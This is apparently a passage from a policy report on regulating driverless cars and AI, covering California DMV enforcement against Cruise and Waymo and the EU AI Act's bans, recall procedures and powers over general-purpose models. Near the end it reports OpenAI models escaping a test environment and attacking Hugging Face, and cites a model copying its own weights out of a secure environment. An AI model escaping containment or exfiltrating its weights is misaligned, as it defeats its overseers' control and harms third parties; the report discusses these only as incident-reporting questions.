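The withheld information triggered the immediate suspension. At the time, the DMV could suspend a permit without notice if a company had misrepresented safety information, or if the cars' performance showed that they were unsafe for the public. It cited both grounds. Cruise had misrepresented the crash by withholding footage of its car driving off with a person underneath, and that footage was also evidence that the cars were unsafe. The DMV might therefore have suspended Cruise even if it had seen everything on 3 October. But the misrepresentation meant that it did not have to rely solely on one very unusual crash. It also made another informal deal hard to defend, because a regulator can only agree limits with a company if it believes what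 the company tells it about its cars.

When a regulator relies on a company's own recordings to find faults, hiding part of a recording is a safety problem as well as bad behaviour. This partly answers Karen Yeung's objection that the enforcement pyramid punishes a firm's attitude more than the harm it does.

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States two days after the suspension. The fines followed in 2024, all of them for what it had failed to disclose:

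| Date | Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

The fines total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. It kept some of the technology for driver assistance in ordinary cars. Losing the permits did more damage than the fines, but a company with Cruise's costs might have given up on robotaxis anyway.

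### Why the DMV wanted middle steps

Pony.ai was one of only two driverless-car companies that the DMV had taken formal action against before 2026. One of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's driverless permit. NHTSA later traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that had switched off the driving system. Pony.ai recalled three cars to repair the software, and NHTSA accepted the repair. The company was testing again by the end of 2022, but with a safety driver.

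Stopping a handful of test cars barely affects the public, but stopping Waymo would disrupt many people's travel, since it carried 1.37 million passengers in California in September 2025 alone. A threat to shut down a service that large over an ordinary fault is hard to believe, as with Ayres and Braithwaite's television regulator, so a regulator with no other power will tend to tolerate the fault or negotiate.

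The August 2023 deal shows that negotiation can be fast. But Cruise could have refused the DMV's request or stopped complying later, and the DMV would then have had to choose between suspending the permit and doing nothing.

City officials had even fewer powers. When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

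### The rules of April 2026

The DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026. The table lists the main enforcement measures for cars in public use.

| Measure | What allows it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an apparent traffic violation | The company passes it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent |
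| Demand for information | An incident, a notice or a credible report, including one posted online | A reasonable time, or less if there may be an imminent hazard |
| Operational restriction | A problem that does not require full suspension | At once if there is an imminent hazard |
| Suspension or revocation with notice | For example, an unreasonable risk of injury, misleading information or an ignored demand for information | 30 days' written notice |
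| Immediate suspension or revocation | For example, an imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information or an open federal recall | At once |

The operational restrictions are the main addition. The DMV can cut the number of cars in an area, limit where and when they drive, ban them from certain roads or in certain weather, lower their speed or require a person on board. If a company's cars kept driving into floodwater, for instance, the DMV could ban them from driving in heavy rain. The company then submits data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

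The DMV still has wide discretion. As Covington points out, the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". They also contain no automatic triggers like those for banks, so the DMV does not have to act after any set number of notices or crashes.

A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The order stays in effect in the meantime. At a hearing on a suspension, the company has to show why the suspension should not continue. The DMV's director or a staff member appointed by the director presides, so the first review takes place inside the agency that issued the order. If the order instead comes with 30 days' notice and the company requests a hearing within ten days, the order cannot take effect until the DMV has held the hearing and made a decision.

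#### Emergency geofencing

Under a state law passed in 2024 and the new rules, local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, for example around a fire, by sending the company a message that marks the area's boundary. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area or stay out of it. Officials set how long the closure lasts and can extend it. They don't need a DMV decision or hearing first, which is reasonable for a closure that covers a few streets for a few hours. The DMV may restrict or suspend a company whose cars violate the closure.

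Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Both duties began on 1 July 2026, after the December power cut, and are aimed at the kind of problem it caused.

#### What companies have to report

Companies with a deployment permit previously did not have to send crash reports to the DMV, although they did so anyway. They must now send the DMV the full report they file under the federal order. If NHTSA cancels that order, California will still require the same reports by the same deadlines.

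The California DMV dropped its "disengagement" reports, which counted how often test cars left autonomous mode. The counts included routine and precautionary handovers, so a cautious test driver could make a good system look bad. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports provided no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had also opposed them.

Companies with driverless cars in public use must report to the DMV every quarter how many miles they drove and how often a car stopped in traffic and needed a person to move it. For each such stop, they must state how long it lasted and whether the car was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. The DMV used to learn about these cases from social media and the news. Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking on faster roads, which can reveal a tendency to cause rear-end collisions.

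The mileage figures allow the DMV to compare companies by their rate of incidents as well as their totals. A company with 40 stuck cars in 10 million miles has a lower rate than one with 10 in 1 million. Quarterly figures arrive too late to deal with a sudden fault, so the DMV can also demand details of a single incident, including video, the software version and any similar cases. Ignoring the demand or giving a misleading answer is now a ground for suspension in itself.

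### Tickets without fines

Since July, police officers in California have been able to issue a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, such as by running a red light. Previously, officers had nobody to ticket when a car was driving itself.

The California State Assembly briefing, written by legislators' staff, criticizes the notices because they carry no specified penalty and it is unclear what, if anything, the DMV will do with them. By contrast, a person who collects tickets pays fines and eventually loses their licence. The process for reporting notices to the DMV is also weak. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice with the car's registration documents, and the company is responsible for sending it to the DMV. The officer has to send the DMV a copy only if there was no stop.

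The DMV says repeated or severe violations can lead to "incremental enforcement actions" and eventually to suspension or revocation of the permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. A notice therefore serves as evidence the DMV can use in a later decision.

I find this mostly convincing. An ordinary traffic fine is too small to matter to Alphabet, and Cruise's $2.1 million in penalties mattered much less than its permits. Robotaxis in a fleet also share software, so thousands of cars may be prone to a mistake that one of them makes, and informing the DMV is more important than collecting a fine. But a fine has the advantage of following from the violation without anyone at the DMV having to decide that the company has gone too far. If officials are reluctant to act, the notices may just accumulate, much as Silicon Valley Bank's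 31 supervisory findings did.

Under a new rule, California will fine companies whose driverless cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had raised the same problem in July, when it warned robotaxi companies to make changes by the end of the month (KFBK, 2026, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*).

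### Waymo's freeway ban

The most important use of the new powers so far concerns construction zones. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026 there were 13 incidents around construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May and filed a voluntary recall with NHTSA in June. It returned to the freeways in late July, after saying it had updated its software.

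The fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

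On 11 November the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits after finding that the company's driverless freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering places where people were working. Waymo may not carry passengers or test driverless cars on any freeway in the state. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company can still use freeways with a trained specialist in the car. This in effect returns Waymo to testing with a safety driver on freeways.

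The DMV acted within a week and before anyone was hurt. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. If the DMV could only have ordered a suspension, it would have had to weigh a few near misses against halting Waymo's entire California service, and it would probably have asked for another voluntary pause. The freeway ban is much less disruptive, mainly making trips longer for some passengers, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

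Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, the ban may also put passengers in more danger when they switch to human-driven cars for their freeway trips. However, an average over all Waymo's driving is weak evidence of how safely its cars drive around workers in a closed lane, and those workers never agreed to take part.

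The order also affected rides outside California, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had been running them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A company that uses much the same software everywhere has good reason to do this, because a fault found in one state is likely to exist in the others.

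The order took effect on 11 November, but the public learned of it only on the 17th. If Waymo received the order on the day it took effect, the deadline for requesting a hearing had passed on the 16th. In its public statement, Waymo did not dispute the order and said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving.

The biggest change from the spring is that the DMV will decide when the cars return. News reports describe both the earlier pause and the return in July as Waymo's decisions, although KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman referring to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents. This time Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations. If the DMV still finds an imminent hazard, the ban stays, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis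 on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The DMV has not announced a timetable or a pass mark. A demanding pass mark might require Waymo to show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one construction closure in 10,000. By the same rule as for Corrin's stroke calls, that would take about 30,000 encounters without an error, most of them simulated.

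## The EU AI Act's prohibitions and its procedure for risky systems

Most AI systems don't need a permit in the European Union, so regulators can't block them by refusing one, the way California's DMV can keep Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways. The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on two other tools. Article 5 bans ten practices, and Articles 79 to 83 give national authorities a procedure for making a company repair, withdraw or recall a particular system. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the procedure in August 2026, but most of the rules it enforces won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

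### The ten banned practices

Eight of the bans date from 2024, and the EU added the two on sexual images in 2026. The examples in the table are invented. The ones in the last column fall outside Article 5 or within one of its exceptions, but they may still break other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

| Banned practice | Inside the ban | Just outside it |
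|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | A chatbot poses as a grandson and talks people out of their savings | A shop recommends products based on past purchases |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | A talking toy dares children to do dangerous stunts | A reading app adapts to a child's level |
| Social scoring | A council refuses someone housing because of their parking fines and online posts | A bank judges a loan application on income and debts |
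| Predicting crime from profiling alone | Police rate a man's risk of burglary from his age and personality | Software helps police assess a suspect whom evidence already links to a burglary |
| Scraping faces for recognition databases | A company copies faces from social media so that clients can identify strangers | A company copies faces to train a generator of imaginary people |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | A call centre scores its staff's moods from their voices | A lorry detects that its driver is tired |
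| Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | A camera sorts visitors by presumed religion | A hospital labels photos by skin colour to check that a cancer test works for everyone |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Police scan a shopping street for known shoplifters | Police search a station for a kidnapped child, with a judge's approval |
| Intimate images without consent | An app undresses a photo of a classmate | An editor brightens an existing nude photo |
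| Child sexual abuse material | A company sells a generator that readily produces it and has no safeguards | Authorised testers check whether a model's safeguards work |

Most of these bans apply to a way of using AI, whatever the technology. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, stresses in its guidance that the same system may be lawful in other situations. Several bans have more than one condition. A manipulative system, for example, is banned only if it uses a harmful technique, gets people to do something they would not otherwise have done, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to *Forbudt brug af AI*, a set of one-page guides from the agency, the harm can be physical or financial, and it can count as significant because it affects many people.

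The Digitaliseringsstyrelsen guide says that under the ban on inferring emotions, an employer may record facial expressions but may not interpret emotions from them. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions. The agency says to interpret the exception for medical and safety purposes narrowly.

A case in Italy is close to the limit of the emotion ban. In May 2026 the country's data protection authority formally warned Myndoor, a startup near Milan, about a plug-in that looks for signs of stress in employees' Slack and Microsoft Teams messages. The warning cited both the GDPR and the AI Act, according to the news site PPC Land. But the Danish guide describes the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, and the words in a chat message are not biometric. It is also debatable whether stress is an emotion or, like tiredness, a physical state.

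### Fines

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities misleading information.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. A startup with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000 for a banned practice, which might not deter it if the practice is its whole business. In such cases, taking the product off the market matters more than the fine, as losing its permits did for Cruise.

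### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems are lawful but must meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
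| High-risk AI in products that need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

According to the law, the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

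The delay will last longer for some systems. If a company has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A job-screening tool that goes on sale in November 2027 might never have to meet the high-risk requirements. Developers of modern AI change their products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements that would count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption does not apply to the Act's bans.

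#### The bans on sexual images

The two new bans followed a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and they work differently from the older ones. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such images, or a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work. A user, whether a person or an organisation, breaks the law only by using a system to make such images, so a designer can lawfully make posters with a generator that lacks the safeguards.

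A company can bring an image generator back within the law by adding filters, blocking certain requests and responding to reports of misuse, whereas a city that runs social scoring can comply only by stopping. For general image tools, the new bans therefore work much like a safety standard, but violations carry the fines that apply to prohibited practices.

That standard will also become stricter over time. Under the law's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. An unchanged generator could therefore become illegal when better filters appear.

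#### More power for the AI Office

The Omnibus also moved some cases from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that already enforced the rules on general-purpose AI models. The office now has sole charge of systems, such as ChatGPT, that come from the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. It is also responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee some areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

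A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the Act has to send the AI Office a request with its reasons. The office then has four months to say whether it will act. In the meantime, the authority can't restrict the system under the AI Act, although privacy regulators keep their own powers. This procedure avoids 27 separate decisions about one chatbot, but it could be very slow in an emergency unless the office chose to move faster.

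Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, which the office can make legally binding. Cruise's 2023 promise to halve its San Francisco fleet was a similar but informal commitment, which California could not enforce. If a company breaks a binding commitment or ignores an order, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for every day it fails to comply. For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. Companies can challenge these decisions at the Court of Justice of the European Union.

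### From an incident to a withdrawal

The procedure for an individual system begins with its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened, within a time limit that depends on the harm.

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
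| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries | 2 days after the provider becomes aware of it |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the provider has to report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, a suspicion is enough. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Otherwise a company could overwrite the faulty version before investigators had examined it.

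Article 20 requires a provider to act without waiting for an order if it has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules. It must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell its distributors and customers. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must inform the authorities. A customer who has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. Much of the Act's protection therefore depends on companies admitting faults in their own products, and a main reason for them to do so is the fines for hiding faults.

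An authority can also start an evaluation on its own initiative. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* requires it to evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk. The authority can demand documents, data sets and, in some cases, source code. The evaluation has no deadline. If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, or within any shorter limit in the EU's rules for that type of product. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues an order.

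If the company does not fix the problem in time, the authority must impose provisional measures in its own country. It can restrict or prohibit the system's supply, or have the system withdrawn or recalled. It then notifies the Commission and the other member countries, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in those countries must take appropriate steps in their own markets.

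If there is an objection, Article 81 applies. The Commission consults the country and the company and must decide within six months of the original notification whether the measure is justified. If it is, every member country must restrict the system; otherwise, the first country must lift its measure.

### One system through the calendar

Hallam is a hypothetical program that ranks job applications. Its maker, a Belgian company, launches it in January 2028 and sells it in nine EU countries. Hallam runs on a small model that can only rank applications, so national authorities supervise it, rather than the AI Office. On 4 September, the maker learns that Hallam has been marking down applicants with North African names. This is a serious incident because it breaches laws against discrimination.

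| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2028 | The maker must start correcting the fault and tell the authority about the risk | Immediately |
| 19 September | Last day for the incident report, which the maker sends that day | 15 days |
| 26 September | Last day for the authority to take appropriate measures on the report; it has begun an evaluation | 7 days |
| 3 November | The authority finishes its evaluation and sends the maker its findings | None for the evaluation |
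| 20 November | After hearing the maker, it orders a correction, withdrawal or recall | At least 10 working days for the maker to respond |
| 11 December | Last day for the maker to comply, but its repair does not work | At most 15 working days |
| 12 December | The authority bans further supply in Belgium and notifies the Commission and other countries | Without undue delay |
| 12 March 2029 | Last day for objections, and one country objects | 3 months |
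| 12 June 2029 | Last day for the Commission to decide | 6 months from notification |

If Hallam's maker resists at every stage, more than three months pass between the discovery and the Belgian ban. The Commission's deadline for settling the matter for the whole EU comes another six months later. While the objection is open, the other countries can evaluate Hallam and act themselves, but they don't have to accept Belgium's findings.

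The EU shortened two of these deadlines for banned practices. Countries have 30 days to object instead of three months, and the Commission has 60 days to decide instead of six months. If Hallam had inferred applicants' religion from their video interviews, the Commission would have had to decide by mid-February. The shorter deadlines start only after the first national restriction, so the authority would still have had unlimited time for its evaluation, and the maker could have had up to 15 working days to comply.

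Article 79 is therefore poorly suited to emergencies, because its measures normally come after an evaluation and a chance to fix the fault. They are provisional because the rest of the EU can still review them. In an emergency, authorities can use the EU's general product rules, which require the withdrawal or recall of a product that poses a serious risk if no milder measure would remove the danger. In urgent cases, an authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. Article 73 refers to these rules when it gives authorities seven days to respond to an incident report. The rules suit an AI system that injures people better than one that discriminates against job applicants, and courts may have to decide how widely they apply.

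A company can challenge an authority's order in the national courts, and national law determines whether the order stays in force during the case. The Act has much less detail about getting a system back on sale, and Article 79 sets no test, pass mark or deadline for lifting a restriction. Hallam's maker would presumably have to show the Belgian authority that the new version treats applicants fairly, but the authority would decide how much evidence is enough.

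### Misclassified, lawful but dangerous, and badly documented systems

The list of high-risk uses has exceptions, and providers decide whether one applies. Hallam's maker might say that its program only does a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting applications into folders. Under Article 80, an authority that doubts this can evaluate the system and order the maker to meet the high-risk requirements. If the maker misclassified the system to avoid those requirements, it can also be fined.

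Article 82 covers a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. Suppose Hallam passes all the required bias tests, which cover sex, age and ethnicity, but gives low scores to people with career gaps, so it rejects almost everyone who has recovered from cancer. The authority can order the maker to remove this risk by a date the authority chooses. It must notify the Commission and the other countries at once, and the Commission then decides whether the measure is justified, this time with no fixed deadline.

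This power is valuable because any set of tests will miss something, as the ratings at Davis-Besse did. The drawback is that a company can follow the rules and still be stopped from selling its system. Article 82 offers some protection by requiring the authority to first complete an evaluation and consult the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

Article 83 deals with paperwork. The authority can require the provider of a high-risk system to fix a missing CE mark (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules), an incorrect declaration of conformity, a missing entry in the EU's database or unavailable technical documents. If the fault continues, the authority must restrict the system or take it off the market. Strict enforcement is useful here because a missing document is much easier to prove than a biased algorithm, and without the technical documents an authority may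 be unable to check anything else.

Authorities can't yet use most of this section of the Act. Articles 73, 82 and 83 formally apply, but they concern high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems don't take effect until December 2027. Article 20 is also delayed. Article 79 covers all AI systems, so authorities can use it now against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules, such as a chatbot that fails to tell people it is an AI. Until December 2027, a discriminatory program like Hallam would mostly be a matter for employment and privacy law.

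### Are the bans too vague?

Companies have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" harm or a "purposefully manipulative" technique, and they risk a fine of up to 7 per cent of their turnover if they get it wrong. The Commission has responded mainly by publishing long guidelines full of examples. These are useful but not binding, since only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The first set also came late, in February 2025, two days after the bans began.

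The European Commission also released draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December 2026, the day the bans took effect, and they are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Makers of ordinary image generators need the guidelines because their products are legal only if their safeguards are adequate. Makers of apps whose only purpose is to undress people in photos can tell without guidelines that they are breaking the law.

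Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a ban that named particular techniques would be easy to design around. But the vagueness matters more in Article 5 than elsewhere in the Act, because the fines are higher. An authority facing an unclear case may prefer to issue a warning or use privacy law, where it can rely on years of court decisions.

### Exceptions for the police

The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. National governments wanted exceptions, and the final law has three. Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

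The safeguards on live recognition are fairly strong on paper. Each use normally needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, the police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data. These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed their own law allowing them.

The Act leaves wider gaps outside its ban on live facial recognition by police. Police may search recorded footage for a face under the weaker high-risk rules. The Act treats a search after a "short delay" as live, so that police can't evade the ban by waiting a moment, but it does not define "short". The ban on inferring emotions applies only to workplaces and schools, so a border guard may use an emotion-recognition system on travellers. The crime-prediction ban applies only when the prediction rests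 *solely* on profiling or personality traits, so adding one relevant fact about the person's conduct might avoid it. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for national security.

Enforcement is also uncertain, because each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. A police force that breaks Article 5 might not be fined, although the authority supervising it could still order it to stop.

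### Are the authorities ready?

Every member country had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025 and choose one as a single point of contact for the public and other governments. Euronews (2025) listed seven countries that had a contact point that September: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. By March 2026 the addition of Italy had brought the total to eight out of 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The European Commission's public list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, had blank entries for France and Germany, and three of the eight contact points were still awaiting final adoption in their own countries.

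The list probably makes the situation look worse than it was. Denmark's entry was also blank, though the country had already divided supervision of the bans among several bodies. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen handles five of the original eight bans, including those on manipulation and social scoring, and the data protection authority handles those on crime prediction and inferring sensitive traits. But when more of the Act took effect in August 2026, the newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor or complaints route. This apparently referred to the newly applicable rules.

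Marcelin cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement across the EU. The objection procedure could make this worse. If a country has no working authority, nobody there is likely to examine another country's restriction on an AI system within three months, and a country that doesn't object in that time is treated as agreeing. The country may then have nobody to take the system off its own market. A company could therefore lose the right to sell a product anywhere in the EU and still be selling it in several countries.

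The Commission can take a country to court for failing to appoint an authority. The Omnibus instead gave countries more time before the high-risk rules apply and moved some of the hardest cases to the AI Office in Brussels. Moving cases there only helps if the office has enough staff. The law promises it "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the Commission itself was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

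### Enforcement so far

National authorities have begun to check for banned practices. Denmark announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections, in telemarketing among other industries, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Call centres are an obvious place to look because software that monitors sales calls can easily be set to assess staff's moods. Italy's warning to Myndoor also cited the Act, but it came from a privacy regulator and carried no fine.

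No authority is publicly known to have fined a company under Article 5 or forced a system off the market under Article 79. Member countries publish their decisions separately, so a minor order could have gone unnoticed. By early December 2026, Article 79 had been in force for only four months, which is less time than Hallam's case would take to reach the objection deadline.

The Commission's first move against undressing apps, on the day the ban began, used a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people get these apps. To go after the makers, an authority would have to find and pursue those behind hundreds of small apps one at a time, and some may have no office in Europe. Two app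 stores can remove most of the apps in a day, but they can't remove those offered on websites that people visit directly.

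## EU powers over general-purpose AI models

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. National authorities can take a biased hiring program off the market, but the Act gives them no power over the model inside it. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test models, and the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. By early December the Commission had announced demands for information but no restrictions or fines.

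### Models, systems and systemic risk

The Act distinguishes a model from the AI systems built on it. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot. One model can run inside thousands of products across the EU, and the companies selling those products often can't inspect or repair the model. Central supervision avoids separate investigations by the 27 member states, few of which could hire enough experts to run their own.

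Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for openly licensed models. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

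A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable or widely used. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

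Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2027, according to ComplianceHub.

### From a report to a recall

The Act doesn't require the Commission to take every step in order, but some steps have preconditions.

| Step | Article | What it requires first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports a serious incident | 55 | The developer learns of the incident |
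| The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, sends an alert | 90 | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group |
| The Commission demands documents or information | 91 | A stated purpose and legal basis |
| The AI Office evaluates the model | 92 | Consultation with member countries; the documents were insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
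| The Commission asks the developer to reduce a systemic risk | 93 | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
| The Commission asks the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
| The Commission imposes a fine | 101 | An intentional or negligent breach; preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

Suppose researchers show that a model will plan a hack of a hospital's network for anyone who asks. The scientific panel could alert the AI Office, and the Commission could demand the developer's test results. If the results left doubts, the office could require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

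Before making a formal request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The developer might offer to block harmful requests from users and watch for suspicious accounts. The Commission can then make that offer binding and close the matter.

Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) requires the Commission to have an evaluation before it asks a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but the text doesn't require one for a recall. This could help in an emergency, when there is no time for months of testing. However, EU measures must be proportionate, so a court might overturn a recall based on weak evidence.

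If a developer doesn't answer a first demand for information, the Commission can send a second and fine the developer if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine developers for misleading answers, for refusing access to a model and for ignoring a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

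A fine may not be enough to make a developer withdraw a profitable model. For a developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion, including €3 billion in the EU, the maximum fine is €600 million, less than three months of its EU sales. The Commission could presumably fine the developer again if it kept refusing to withdraw the model. If the developer also makes the chatbot built on the model, the AI Office can use its separate powers over AI systems, which include daily penalties.

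Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, though in urgent cases it can act before they respond. They can challenge its decisions at the Court of Justice, but a challenge suspends a decision only if the court orders it. Article 93 sets no test for returning a recalled model to the market.

### What counts as a serious incident?

Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The definition covers the same harms that providers of high-risk systems must report to national authorities, including deaths, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, whether caused directly or indirectly. Legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and did not adapt the definition. It fits cyberattacks badly,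 as an incident in July 2026 showed. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack involving about 700 AI agents. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. The only category that might apply is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. OpenAI reported the attack, but on that reading it had no duty to do so.

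Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue for a wider reading in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. Because the model causes the breach in that example, the lawyers infer that the guidelines also cover a model that attacks someone else. The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is clearer. It requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days if their model's involvement led to it, even indirectly.

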